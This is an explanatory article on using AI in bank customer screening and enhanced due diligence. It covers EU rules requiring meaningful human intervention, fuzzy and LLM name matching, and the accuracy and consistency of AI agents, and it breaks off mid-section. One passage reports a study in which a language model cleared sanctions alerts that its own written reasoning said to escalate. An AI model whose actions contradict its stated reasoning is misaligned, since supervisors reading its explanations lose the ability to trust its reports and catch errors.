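# AI in Customer Screening and Enhanced Due Diligence: Over-reliance, Unexplained Scores and Accountability

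## What customer checks involve and where AI enters

Customer due diligence is the set of checks on identity, ownership and purpose that a bank or other regulated firm must make on every customer. Governments require it mainly to stop money laundering, which is passing criminal money through legitimate channels to hide its source, but also to stop terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. For higher-risk customers, the firm must carry out enhanced due diligence, a deeper inquiry that includes finding out where their money comes from.

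Much of the work used to be manual. Software now compares names with official lists, searches the news, scores the customer's risk and drafts the file, and sometimes it closes a case that no employee has looked at. Problems arise when an employee accepts wrong output, or when nobody at the firm can explain the score that led it to turn a customer away, even though someone must still answer for the decision.

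The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. It adopted its present Recommendations in February 2012 and has amended them many times since, most recently in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to the standard, according to *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023), a chapter in *Money, Power, and AI*. Banks must identify both new and existing customers and verify their identities. They must also monitor transactions and report to the national financial intelligence agency when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

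Politically exposed persons, people who hold or have held a prominent public function, get special attention. An official who awards contracts can take bribes for them, and the money may well end up in a relative's account, so the standard also covers relatives and close associates. In its 2012 wording, Recommendation 12 required extra measures for every foreign politically exposed person, but for domestic ones only where the relationship carried a higher risk. The rest of the standard also depends on risk, and in February 2025 FATF revised it so that countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

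### The ordinary check and the enhanced one

FATF addresses governments, and a bank's duties depend on the law where it operates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) sets out these duties in detail. It applies from 10 July 2027 and binds firms directly. Under the earlier directive, each member state wrote the rules into its own law, with uneven results. The regulation covers lawyers, estate agents, casinos, crypto firms and football clubs as well as banks.

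For an ordinary customer, the firm must establish the customer's identity and verify it, for instance with a passport or electronic identification. It must understand what the account is for and what the customer does for a living. It must also check whether the customer is under sanctions, and whether he or she is a politically exposed person or close to one. If the customer is a company, the firm must find its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. A 25% stake is enough to make someone a beneficial owner. For indirect stakes, the firm generally multiplies the percentages along the chain, so someone who owns half of a holding company that owns half of the customer has a 25% stake and qualifies. A firm that cannot complete these checks must turn the customer away or end any existing relationship, and consider reporting a suspicion.

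Firms carry out enhanced due diligence in cases specified by law and when they find a higher risk themselves. The European Union specifies several cases, including customers from high-risk countries, applicants for residence in return for investment, politically exposed persons, and clients with total assets of at least 50 million euros who entrust at least 5 million euros of those assets to a firm's personalised services. Separately, a firm must examine the origin, destination and purpose of the money in any transaction that is complex, is unusually large, follows an unusual pattern or has no apparent reason.

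For most higher-risk customers, the regulation lists extra measures from which the firm chooses in proportion to the risk. The firm can ask for more information about the customer, the owners and the intended business, require a senior manager's approval, or monitor the account more closely. It can also insist that the first payment come from an account in the customer's own name at a bank with comparable standards. Finally, it can ask about the source of funds, which is where this particular money came from, such as the sale of a house, and the source of wealth, which is how the customer acquired their wealth overall, including the house. With a serving politically exposed person, the firm must get senior approval, establish the source of both wealth and funds, and keep up closer monitoring.

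### Oleksandr Petrenko

A fictional applicant illustrates questions that the rules do not settle. Oleksandr Petrenko, born on 12 March 1971, imports medical equipment. He wants to open an account and deposit 2.4 million euros, which he says came from selling a property. His brother was a deputy health minister until six years ago.

Suppose the bank is in the European Union and the new regulation already applies. The European Union counts deputy ministers as politically exposed persons, whichever country they serve. Siblings count as family only when the official holds office at about that level or above. If the brother had been an ordinary member of parliament, Petrenko would fall outside the definition, unless the member state had widened it. In this case, Petrenko was a politically exposed person's relative while his brother held office, and all three compulsory measures would have applied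 to him.

Once an official leaves office, the duty becomes less strict. The bank must still apply at least one measure from the menu for at least 12 months, and after that for as long as the former office still poses a risk. The same applies to relatives. In Petrenko's case the 12 months ended five years ago, and no rule sets a date when the remaining risk ends, so the bank has to judge that itself.

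This can be argued either way. Petrenko trades in goods that health ministries buy or regulate, and a favour from his brother's time in office could have paid for the property he has now sold. But six years is a long time, a property sale is an ordinary source of money, and nothing in the facts suggests either man did anything wrong. If his family tie and line of business were enough on their own, it is hard to see when the risk would end.

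The bank will probably have to ask about the 2.4 million euros anyway, since the deposit may well be unusually large for an importer, though it is too small to trigger the rule on very rich clients. The judgement affects how far back the questions go, whether a senior manager may have to approve the account, and how soon the bank reviews the file again. The bank must update the file at least once a year for a customer under enhanced measures and at least every five years for everyone else.

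### From the first name check to the report

The checks follow a rough order, though the steps overlap and repeat. They start with name matching. The bank records Petrenko's full name, date and place of birth, nationality and address, and software compares these details with sanctions lists and databases of politically exposed persons. A possible match raises an alert for someone to review.

The bank then gathers evidence: the contract of sale, the land register, tax returns or company accounts, and any press coverage of him. It uses this evidence to assign him a customer risk rating, a score or category that determines how closely the bank examines and monitors him. Many systems send the file to a person if the score is above a set threshold.

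Human review usually has two levels. Level-1 reviewers clear routine alerts, often quickly, because a different date of birth may be enough to show that the customer is not the person on the list. Alerts they cannot clear go to level 2 for a fuller investigation. Then someone decides whether to accept the customer, and a senior manager may have to approve the decision.

Staff who deal with the customer collect the documents, analysts review the alerts, and a compliance officer runs the daily controls. The European Union also requires one member of the firm's management to be responsible for compliance as a whole. A firm may outsource much of the work, but it must generally still decide for itself what risk profile to give a customer and whether to accept them, and approve the criteria for identifying suspicious transactions. The EU regulation also limits how far software may make such decisions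 without a person.

If the bank accepts Petrenko, it monitors him. It compares his transactions with what it knows about his business, updates the file when his circumstances change, and checks his name again whenever the authorities add someone to a sanctions list.

Any of these steps can lead to a suspicious activity report, even a failed application, because the duty to report covers attempted transactions. In the European Union, the compliance officer sends the report to the national financial intelligence unit. The bank must hold back the transaction until it has reported. If it hears nothing from the unit within three working days, it may go ahead after assessing the risk. The bank must not tell Petrenko that it has reported him or is considering it.

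### Three kinds of system under one name

People in the industry use the word AI for systems that have little in common. The oldest kind applies fixed rules written by the bank or its supplier, such as raising an alert for any deposit above a certain sum from a certain country. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* compares such a system to a decision tree whose outliers go to a compliance officer. Fixed rules make it easy to see why an alert arose, but money launderers can also learn the thresholds and stay below them.

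Rules for matching names have to allow for differences in spelling, because spellings vary and names from any other alphabet can be written in Latin letters in more than one way. Fuzzy matching does this by measuring how similar two names are. A common measure counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other. Oleksandr becomes Aleksandr with one change and Alexander with four. To get a similarity score for Oleksandr and Aleksandr, the one change is divided by the name's nine letters and the result is subtracted from 1, which gives about 0.89. Whether that score raises an alert depends on the bank's threshold. Nothing in this system learns from data, so it arguably isn't AI.

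A statistical model learns from data. In supervised learning, developers give the model past cases labelled, for example, as suspicious or harmless, and it learns which combinations of features went with each label. In unsupervised learning, the model groups unlabelled customers or transactions into clusters so that unusual ones stand out. Such models can weigh many more features than a person could write rules for, but nobody has written down the reasons for their results. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* points out that a neural network may contain hundreds of millions of connections, each of which contributes a little to the result.

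The newest systems work with text. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to read and write prose from large amounts of text. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools, such as web search, over several steps to reach a conclusion. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent for anti-money-laundering (AML) work that finds adverse media, which is published information linking a customer to crime, corruption or other misconduct. Older tools searched for the customer's name together with words associated with financial crime, and they either left many irrelevant results or needed people to sort through them.

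Chernakov and colleagues' agent searches the web for a person's name, retrieves the top ten results and splits the pages into overlapping passages. For each document, it selects the passages relevant to each of three questions and passes them to the language model, which returns a number between 0 and 1 and a written reason. The questions are whether the document describes a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's reported activity is. The agent then combines the answers into an overall score with a short justification. The first question doesn't distinguish between people who share a name, so an article about a different Oleksandr Petrenko would also match. A bank could add a date of birth to the search or rewrite the questions, and for common names it would surely have to.

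One file may pass through all of these systems, and a reviewer who sees only a score of "0.89" cannot tell what it means. From a name matcher, it measures how similar the spelling of two names is. From a statistical model, it can be an estimate of how often similar customers turned out badly, if someone has checked the model's scores against real outcomes. From a language model, it is a subjective rating.

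### False positives and misses

A false positive is an alert or a high score for a customer who is harmless or is not the listed person. The system could produce one about Petrenko by confusing him with a namesake, or by describing him correctly but overrating the risk he poses. A miss, or false negative, is a customer whom the system or a reviewer should have flagged or escalated but did not. A miss can also happen after an alert, if a reviewer closes one that was justified.

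Stricter settings generally produce more false positives and looser ones more misses, but firms reliably notice only the false positives. Each false positive takes up a reviewer's time, and the customer may complain about the delay. A miss leaves either no alert or a closed one, and the customer who got through has good reason to keep quiet. The firm treats the account as ordinary unless the miss is exposed, perhaps years later, by a police inquiry, a newspaper investigation or a look-back, which is a later re-examination of closed alerts and accepted customers.

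A bank that screens 10,000 applicants might receive 200 alerts, of which its reviewers find 10 justified. It then knows that it had 190 false positives. But it can't tell from its records whether the other 9,800 applicants are all honest, in which case the system missed nobody, or include 30 criminals, in which case it missed three out of every four. Developers often have to build the next statistical model from these same records, which would label those 30 criminals as harmless.

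## Deciding which judgements a machine may make

A bank can't use its own records to count the cases its screening missed, so it depends on people to notice them. People can only notice what they see, which depends on how much of the work the bank gives to software. The bank can let software gather the facts, recommend a decision, close low-risk cases, or accept and refuse customers without human involvement.

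### Four degrees of delegation

The most modest use of software is to gather facts. In Oleksandr Petrenko's file, it would collect the contract of sale, the land register entry and the press coverage, and an analyst would read them and decide. If the software misreads a figure, the analyst can catch the error by opening the contract, but an omission is much harder to catch. If the search misses a court notice about the property because the notice spells his name differently, the file still looks complete and nothing in it prompts the analyst to search again.

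When software also recommends a decision, the analyst sees the same evidence with a conclusion attached, such as "low risk, accept". The analyst can in principle still see every error that was visible before, but people do follow wrong recommendations, and an analyst who reads only the software's summary won't notice a document it leaves out.

Once software closes low-risk cases by itself, people see only the cases it leaves open and any closed cases the bank samples for review. If the software wrongly rates Petrenko as low-risk, an analyst will probably never open the contract. The sample might include his file, but when wrongly closed cases are rare, most samples will contain none.

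The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) would accept this within limits. Its draft guidelines of June 2026 cover the monitoring of existing customers. According to Mondaq's *AMLA Publishes Draft Guidelines On Ongoing Monitoring Under Article 26(5) AMLR*, firms could close cases automatically only where automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of risk. This condition offers limited protection because the software does the analysis, so a case it misjudges as harmless would still meet the condition.

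If software accepts and refuses customers on its own, a person reviews a decision only when somebody complains or an auditor asks about it. The bank then gives up its last routine chance to catch a money launderer before the money moves.

The consultancy McKinsey suggests choosing between these options by the impact of the decision. According to Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026), McKinsey would have a person authorise every credit decision, fraud resolution and grant of privileged access to systems, while for medium-risk tasks a person could review samples chosen by documented criteria. In customer screening, however, a routine task can involve a high-risk customer. Clearing name matches is repetitive and most matches are harmless, but occasionally the customer is the person on the list.

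### The decisions that need a person in the European Union

From 10 July 2027, no firm covered by the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation may leave acceptance and refusal entirely to software, although football agents and professional clubs have until 10 July 2029. Article 76(5) allows firms to adopt decisions that result from automated processes, including profiling and AI systems, on three conditions. The systems may process only data that the firm obtained through customer due diligence, which would seem to rule out, say, a shopping profile bought for marketing. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report. And some decisions require "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness of such a decision". These are decisions to:

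- enter into a business relationship with a customer, or refuse to
- maintain an existing relationship, or refuse to
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside any continuing relationship
- increase or decrease the extent of the customer due diligence measures.

The list includes acceptances, so a bank can't have its staff review only the customers it might turn away. It also includes changes in how closely the bank checks a customer. If a new score would reduce the checks on Petrenko, a person has to intervene at that point, even though nobody has accepted or refused him yet.

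Closing an alert isn't on the list, so a bank could argue that software may clear a possible sanctions match on its own. The argument is plausible for an existing customer whose account carries on as before. It is weaker for an applicant, because if the software has already closed the only alert, the person who approves the account sees a file with no open alerts, and the software has more or less made the decision.

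Data protection law has dealt with a similar problem. Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026), a vendor's article on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, cites a late 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a score can itself count as an automated decision. If the courts interpret Article 76(5) similarly, a bank would need to involve a person in at least some automatic closures. No court will settle that before the provision applies.

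### What "meaningful" could demand

Article 76(5) does not define "meaningful", but the intervention it requires is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate, which a signature alone can't do. Whoever reviews a refusal of Petrenko must be able to find any mistake in it. The reviewer needs the contract and the articles as well as the score, enough time to read them, and enough experience to know what an ordinary property sale looks like. The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the software before the decision takes effect.

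*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should also set criteria for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. A bank can test competence and knowledge, for instance by adding files with known errors to the queue, but it is hard to see how it would test character.

Time may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. According to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, one person can typically supervise 20 or more AI agents. If each of 20 agents takes 40 minutes over a file, the supervisor receives a finished file every two minutes on average, which is not long enough to read a contract of sale. McKinsey proposes that people handle only the exceptions, apart from general oversight and coaching. That leaves more time for each exception, but the remaining files get no individual review, even though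 the European Union will require meaningful human intervention in every acceptance.

A reviewer must also understand the tool well enough to disagree with it. AMLA's draft guidelines require oversight, challenge and explainability, including for tools bought from outside suppliers, but they do not require full technical interpretability. The Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) asks AMLA to confirm that firms can meet these requirements without access to source code, model parameters or training data. The association's members include PayPal, Revolut and Wise.

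The request seems reasonable for a single file, since a reviewer can check Petrenko's contract without reading any code. But no single file will reveal a systematic error, such as a tool underrating everyone whose money comes from property. A bank that can't inspect the training data has to find such an error by running the tool on cases whose answers it already knows, and the supplier would have to allow these tests. The bank remains responsible either way under further draft guidelines that AMLA published on 26 November 2026. Arthur Cox's *AMLA Consults On AML Outsourcing, Reliance And Third-Party Arrangements* (2026) explains that these guidelines cover bought-in screening tools as well as outsourcing.

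### The AI Act and the rules elsewhere

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, adds little. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by area in Annex III, including credit scoring. According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would ordinarily keep anti-money-laundering systems off that list, unless a system's purpose is linked to credit assessment and the bank also intends to use it for that. So the high-risk duties would not normally apply to a model that rated Petrenko's laundering risk, but they would apply if it also decided on his overdraft.

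The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, which depends on its purpose and area of use. Arthur Cox reported that the Commission agreed in principle in May 2026 to substantially defer the deadlines for the high-risk duties. It is a little odd that the AI Act sets stricter duties for a system that helps decide whether someone gets a loan than for one that helps decide whether the same person may have a bank account at all. For account decisions, most of the safeguards have to come from Article 76(5) of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation.

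In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows firms to make most significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, provided that the person can make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. The act sets tighter conditions for especially sensitive data. A review on request may serve a customer whom the bank has wrongly refused nearly as well as a review before the decision. But it will not catch a criminal whom the bank has wrongly accepted, because the criminal will not ask for one.

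The United States has no anti-money-laundering rule specific to AI, and its regulators have given only limited guidance, according to *Managing team size to include AI Coworkers*, a blog post by Moody's, which sells compliance tools. Examiners apply the ordinary rules on monitoring and reporting suspicious activity. They may also compare what a bank said about its use of AI with what it does, which could be a problem for a bank that promised to support its investigators and then dismissed them. Moody's regards keeping a person "in the loop" as consistent with supervisors' expectations, which is weaker than saying the law requires it.

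In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the risk of each, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that risk. Bank of Singapore already uses an AI agent to write reports on the source of clients' wealth, according to Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has encouraged banks to adopt AI, and in 2024 asked them to study its use in monitoring for suspicious activity. That year it also told them to keep a person in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers.

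### Tasks with a record to check against

Some tasks in a file have answers that anyone can check against a record, such as Petrenko's date of birth in his passport, the owner of the property in the land register, and the price in the contract. But no record on file can settle whether an importer of medical equipment could plausibly have acquired a property worth 2.4 million euros, or whether his brother's former office still matters.

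McKinsey's October 2026 report on AI agents and financial crime found the same divide in performance, according to CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese account of it. AI did better where data could easily verify the answer, and worse at judging whether behaviour was reasonable, whether information about someone's wealth was consistent, and whether negative news concerned the right person.

A bank can measure how often the software gets dates of birth wrong within a day, by checking a few hundred of its answers against passports. But it can only check an assessment of plausibility against an analyst's, and two good analysts may disagree.

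But many judgements have parts that software can check. Suppose Petrenko paid 900,000 euros for the property, and his tax returns from that time show an income of 60,000 a year. Software can find both figures and calculate that the price was 15 times his annual income. A person should decide whether a loan, an inheritance or a bribe filled the gap, and will probably have to ask Petrenko.

Even a checkable task may not suit a language model. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested three openly available models as level-1 reviewers. The alerts concerned synthetic customers, some built from real entries on the UK and EU sanctions lists, and a written policy set out when a difference in name or date of birth was enough to clear someone. The models described the date comparison correctly in about 98% of alerts, but they still failed to escalate between 1.5% and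 2.2% of the listed people flagged by ordinary fuzzy matching.

A fixed rule that compared the dates did better on safety. At first it too seemed to miss 1.8%, but Huyut traced all of those misses to 21 customers whose dates were wrong because of a programming mistake. Without them, the rule missed nobody. However, it created more work, sending 24.4 innocent customers to level 2 for every 1,000 screened, compared with between 0.6 and 16.9 for the models. The models, unlike the rule, could recognise that a similar-looking surname was a different name. Huyut therefore recommends putting a fixed date check first and escalating every doubt about a name. One model also cleared alerts that, according to its own written reasoning, should have been escalated, so a supervisor who samples only the explanations could approve the work and miss the error.

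### What McKinsey and Incore Bank measured

McKinsey also published figures on the consistency of AI agents, meaning how often they give the same answer when they process the same input again. Consistency ranged from 72% to 100% across published evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. In the evaluation with the lowest consistency, roughly one run in four gave a different answer.

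If a program assesses 1,000 files twice and 72% of the second answers match the first, 280 files get two different answers. Where a question has one right answer, at least one of the two must be wrong. The two runs therefore contain at least 280 wrong answers, an average of 140 per run. The real number could be much higher, because the software can make the same mistake both times. For example, a program that rated every customer low-risk would be 100% consistent but would miss every high-risk customer. A bank normally runs each file only once, so it can't tell which 280 customers would have got a different answer on another run.

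McKinsey's report also describes a bank that ran ten evaluations across its customer onboarding process and required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency. These minimums show what the bank was willing to accept, not how accurate the software was. An 80% minimum allows up to 200 wrong answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for a first draft that an analyst checks line by line, but it would be alarming for decisions that nobody checks.

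Kyndryl (2026), the technology company that built a system for Incore Bank with Google's models, announced "up to 99% accuracy" after a trial at the Swiss bank, which serves other businesses. The figure refers to extracting data from onboarding documents, such as reading a name or an address off a form. PYMNTS's headline, *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks*, is much broader. It is useful for a system to copy Petrenko's stated source of funds correctly, but the statement may still be a lie.

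Even when a machine only copies data, 99% accuracy can leave errors in many files. If 99% is the rate for each item of data, a file has 40 items and the errors are independent, about a third of files will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). "Up to 99%" also suggests that some results were lower.

All these sources have something to sell. McKinsey advises banks on installing such systems, and its productivity results come mainly from its own projects at European banks in 2025 and 2026. Kyndryl wants more customers for its software. These interests are a reason to want the same tests run by someone who doesn't profit from the results. They don't make the figures false, and McKinsey had little commercial reason to publish a number as poor as 72%.

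### Why banks want to delegate anyway

Manual checking has serious faults of its own. Banks often assign 10 to 15% of their employees to customer checks and anti-money-laundering work, according to McKinsey's report. BCG's *The Know Your Customer Agentic AI Revolution* puts financial crime operations at up to 5% of a bank's total costs, and says that even at leading institutions nearly half of all updates to customer files still rely on manual tasks. Honest customers can wait weeks and get repeated requests for documents. Analysts are also inconsistent. One may search ten years of news and another two, and an analyst may let through an alert on Friday afternoon that they would have questioned on Monday morning. A fair test would therefore give the same files twice to the analysts as well as to the machine.

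McKinsey estimates that AI agents could cut the time spent on customer checks by 30 to 70%. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports that McKinsey has seen banks reduce human processing time by more than 40% in investigations of suspicious transactions. The agents' reports were also more complete than the analysts' when measured against a checklist, and they used the same periods and structure every time. Both help anyone who has to audit the files later. But a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion, and Commerzbank's Hans-Georg Beyer said in the same article that "all judgments remain with our team".

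The savings look smaller once a bank pays for proper supervision. According to McKinsey, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running cost when an AI agent performs a customer service task in banking. Checking less is therefore the obvious way to save money, and McKinsey includes moving from checking every output to checking samples among the measures that could together cut costs by more than half. It warns that banks should think carefully before doing this in regulated work. In the European Union, checking only samples is unlikely to satisfy Article 76(5) for the decisions it lists.

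Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, would prohibit much of this. It told AMLA that automated risk profiling to fight crime leads to discrimination and exclusion, that its value is very limited, and that companies as well as governments should have to stop. It cites the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which in May 2026 called on the government to end data-driven profiling for detecting fraud and crime. The Commission's advice concerned the government, but Privacy First extends it to banks because they perform a public task here. That is a fair point about banks' responsibilities, but it doesn't establish that their systems fail in the same way. A ban would also return the decisions to analysts, who can discriminate too. Still, the objection has force against a risk score built from nationality or occupation, though very little against software that compares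 two dates of birth.

### Dividing up the Petrenko file

The split below assumes the bank is in the European Union and Article 76(5) already applies. "Both" means software does the first pass and a person has to look at the result.

| Step | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy his details from the passport and forms | Both | Software is good at this, but a wrong birth date would spoil every later check, so a person compares the key details with the passport. |
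| Compare his date of birth with the sanctions lists | Software | The lists supply the answer. A fixed rule should do it, since the language models tested by Huyut cleared some listed people. |
| Decide whether a similar name is his | Both | Software can clear a match when the birth dates clearly conflict. Any doubt about the name goes to a person. |
| Collect the contract, register entry, tax returns and press coverage | Both | Software searches faster. A person should ask what is missing, because a gap in the file raises no alert. |
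| Compare the price and the owner with the land register | Software | A record settles the question, and a mismatch can go straight to an analyst. |
| Decide whether a damaging article is about him | Both | Software can point out matching ages and places, but McKinsey found AI weaker at this. |
| Judge whether his wealth is plausible | Person | No record contains the answer, and someone may need to question him. |
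| Judge whether his brother's former office still matters | Person | No rule answers this, so someone at the bank has to decide and give reasons. |
| Set his risk rating | Both | Software can calculate it. A person must intervene if it would change the extent of the checks. |
| Draft the report | Both | Software can link each statement to its source, and the analyst who signs has to open the sources. |
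| Accept or refuse him | Person | Article 76(5) requires meaningful human intervention whichever way the decision goes. |
| Watch his later transactions | Both | No one could read them all. Software picks out the unusual ones and a person investigates. |
| Decide whether to report a suspicion | Person | It is a judgement with serious consequences for him, and he can't use Article 76(5) to obtain an explanation of it. |

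## Matching customers against sanctions lists

Sanctions screening starts by comparing the customer's name with every name on the official lists and raising an alert for each one that is similar enough. A person or a program then reviews each alert to judge whether the customer is the listed person. Under *OFAC FAQ 5*, guidance from the US Treasury's sanctions office, a firm escalates the case if several details match, such as name and date of birth. It may go ahead if it can reasonably determine that the match is not valid.

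A wrongly cleared alert stays on file, where a later sample might find it. But if the search misses a match, there is no alert to review, and nobody compares the birth dates.

### How a search scores two names

Different versions of fuzzy matching give different scores for the same names. The measure that gave Oleksandr and Aleksandr 0.89 gives Oleksandr and Alexander 0.56. RapidFuzz, an open-source software library, also has a version that counts only insertions and deletions, so that replacing a letter takes two steps, and divides the total by the combined length of both names. This version gives the second pair 0.67, so a threshold only makes sense for the formula it was chosen for.

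Full names are also hard to match because people leave out middle names and in some countries the surname comes first. The token-set score in RapidFuzz handles this by splitting each name into words and sorting them into shared and unshared words. It makes several comparisons from these groups and keeps the highest score, from 0 to 100. If every word of the shorter name appears in the longer one, the score is 100, whatever else the longer name contains.

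A few ordinary differences in a name can still cause screening to miss a match. In February 2023 Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland, opened an account for a man under UK sanctions. According to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the name on his British passport differed from the sanctions list entry by one changed letter and one extra letter in the first name, a missing middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The notice does not name him, but Greenberg Traurig's *UK’s OFSI Imposes £160,000 Penalty on Bank of Scotland* identifies him as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol.

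The differences come from transliteration, which is writing a name from one alphabet in the letters of another. The Russian letter я can become "ya" or "ia", and the ending of Дмитрий can become "y" or "ii". At the time the UK list had a single Latin spelling, Dmitry Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov, according to Lursoft's *Dmitrii Vladimirovich Ovsyannikov*. OFSI's description of the passport fits "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov", the spelling used by the National Crime Agency (NCA, 2025). The token-set score handles either kind of difference well, but not both together:

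| Customer's name | Difference from the listed name | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dmitry Ovsyannikov | No middle name | 100 |
| Dmitrii Vladimirovich Ovsiannikov | Two words respelt | 92.3 |
| Dmitrii Ovsiannikov | Both | 62.7 |

With a threshold of 85, the first two names raise an alert but the last, the passport name, does not. It shares no complete word with the listed name, so the formula puts the words of each name in alphabetical order and compares the results letter by letter. The listed name becomes "Dmitry Ovsyannikov Vladimirovich", which has 32 characters including spaces. The passport name has 19. Turning the first into the second takes 16 deletions and 3 insertions, a total of 19 edits, so the similarity is 1 − 19/(32 + 19) = 0.627. Most of the deletions are letters of the missing middle name, which did not lower the score when the other words matched.

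OFSI does not say which formula the bank used, so this shows only how such a miss can arise. A more complete list would have prevented the miss. OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2023) amended the entry five months after the account was opened, and the entry now includes "Dmitrii Vladimirovich Ovsiannikov", against which the passport spelling scores 100.

The bank's commercial list of politically exposed persons contained the spelling it needed, and a check against that list raised an alert the day after the account opened. The review began 13 days later. The reviewer found news showing that the customer had been on the sanctions lists, but wrongly concluded that both the EU and the UK had removed him, when only the EU had. The bank had not explicitly told staff to pass every possible sanctions link to specialists. Another £75,000 came into the account before the bank restricted it on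 24 February. OFSI eventually fined the bank £160,000, half of what it would have imposed without voluntary disclosure. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) draws the lesson that "Automation is not a safety net", though the manual review also failed in this case.

### Thresholds and embeddings

Lowering the threshold enough to catch the sanctioned man under his passport spelling would also flag many unrelated men called Dmitry. A Dmitry Ivanov, for example, would score 63.2 against the same entry, slightly more than the sanctioned man, because he shares the first name and his surname is short. A bank could accept a lower name score when the birth dates agree, which would separate the two men unless they shared a birth date.

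The European Banking Authority recommends fuzzy matching and requires firms to test their screening tools regularly, including how the settings are calibrated, according to Vixio's *EBA Unveils Final Guidelines To Strengthen EU Sanctions Compliance*. The choice of test names matters, because a test that used only exact copies of listed names would have passed a system that misses Ovsiannikov.

Embeddings offer a way round the spelling. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a piece of text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar numbers. Two names can then be close even if they share no letters, as with Дмитрий and Dmitrii. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows:

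cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers or more, and none of them stands for anything as simple as a letter. An analyst can recount the 19 insertions and deletions above by hand, but can't work out why a cosine came to 0.81.

### Language models on company names and addresses

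A language model can also use information that a letter count lacks, such as "Int'l" being short for "International". In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Federal Reserve Board researchers Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured how much this helps. They compared each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists with an identical copy, an unrelated string, a variant with the same meaning and a lookalike with a different meaning. GPT-4o, which was not in the main test, helped write the variants and lookalikes, and the researchers reviewed them. Eight models from four families each scored all 2,756 comparisons from 0 to 100.

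The strongest fuzzy matching method was a formula that chooses between several measures, applied after the researchers cleaned up the text, for example by changing "ltd" to "limited". The four larger models gave 92% fewer false positives than this formula and detected 11% more true matches, averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95. The 11% is relative, so if the formula had found 80 out of 100 true matches, the models would have found about 89. The smaller models detected just as many and cut false positives by 80%.

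Simple text replacements provide some of the benefit without a language model. On the raw text, the models detected 40% more matches than the average of the simpler fuzzy measures. After 54 replacements for terms such as "ltd", the gap shrank to about 17%. The models' reduction in false positives hardly changed, presumably because no replacement rule can show that Via Ricci and Via Rocci are different streets.

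The models were also slow. The larger ones took an average of three minutes to make 400 comparisons, or 0.45 seconds each, while the fuzzy formulas took seven milliseconds for all 400. Checking one new customer against a list of 7,000 people, one after another, would take a larger model more than 50 minutes and a fuzzy formula about an eighth of a second. The larger models are fast enough to judge a few alerts on a new account, but too slow to search the whole list.

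Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that treats a fuzzy score below 45 as no match and one above 98 as a match, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. This cut the running time by 45% with practically no loss of accuracy. The reduction would presumably be larger in a real search, where most comparisons are between unrelated names. However, the researchers chose the two limits using the same data they tested them on.

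The language models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. Allen and Hatfield see this as an advantage because a bank could set a high threshold without losing many matches. But it also removes a way to reduce misses. A bank using fuzzy matching can lower the threshold and accept more alerts, but doing the same with a language model does little to recover a true match that the model scored at 3.

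These results are of little use for matching a name like Oleksandr Petrenko. The study left out people's names because the US lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them, and all ten countries in the sample use the Latin alphabet. Names on the US lists most often come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi.

### Recall and the price of a miss

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) covers people as well as companies, and uses far more data. OpenSanctions combines sanctions lists, registers of politically exposed persons and similar sources into one database, and its analysts decide which records describe the same person or company. The researchers published 755,540 of these decisions, from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, and used samples of them to test OpenSanctions' own matcher and several language models. The matcher, which the researchers call rule-based,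 weighs 18 features such as name similarity, dates and identity numbers.

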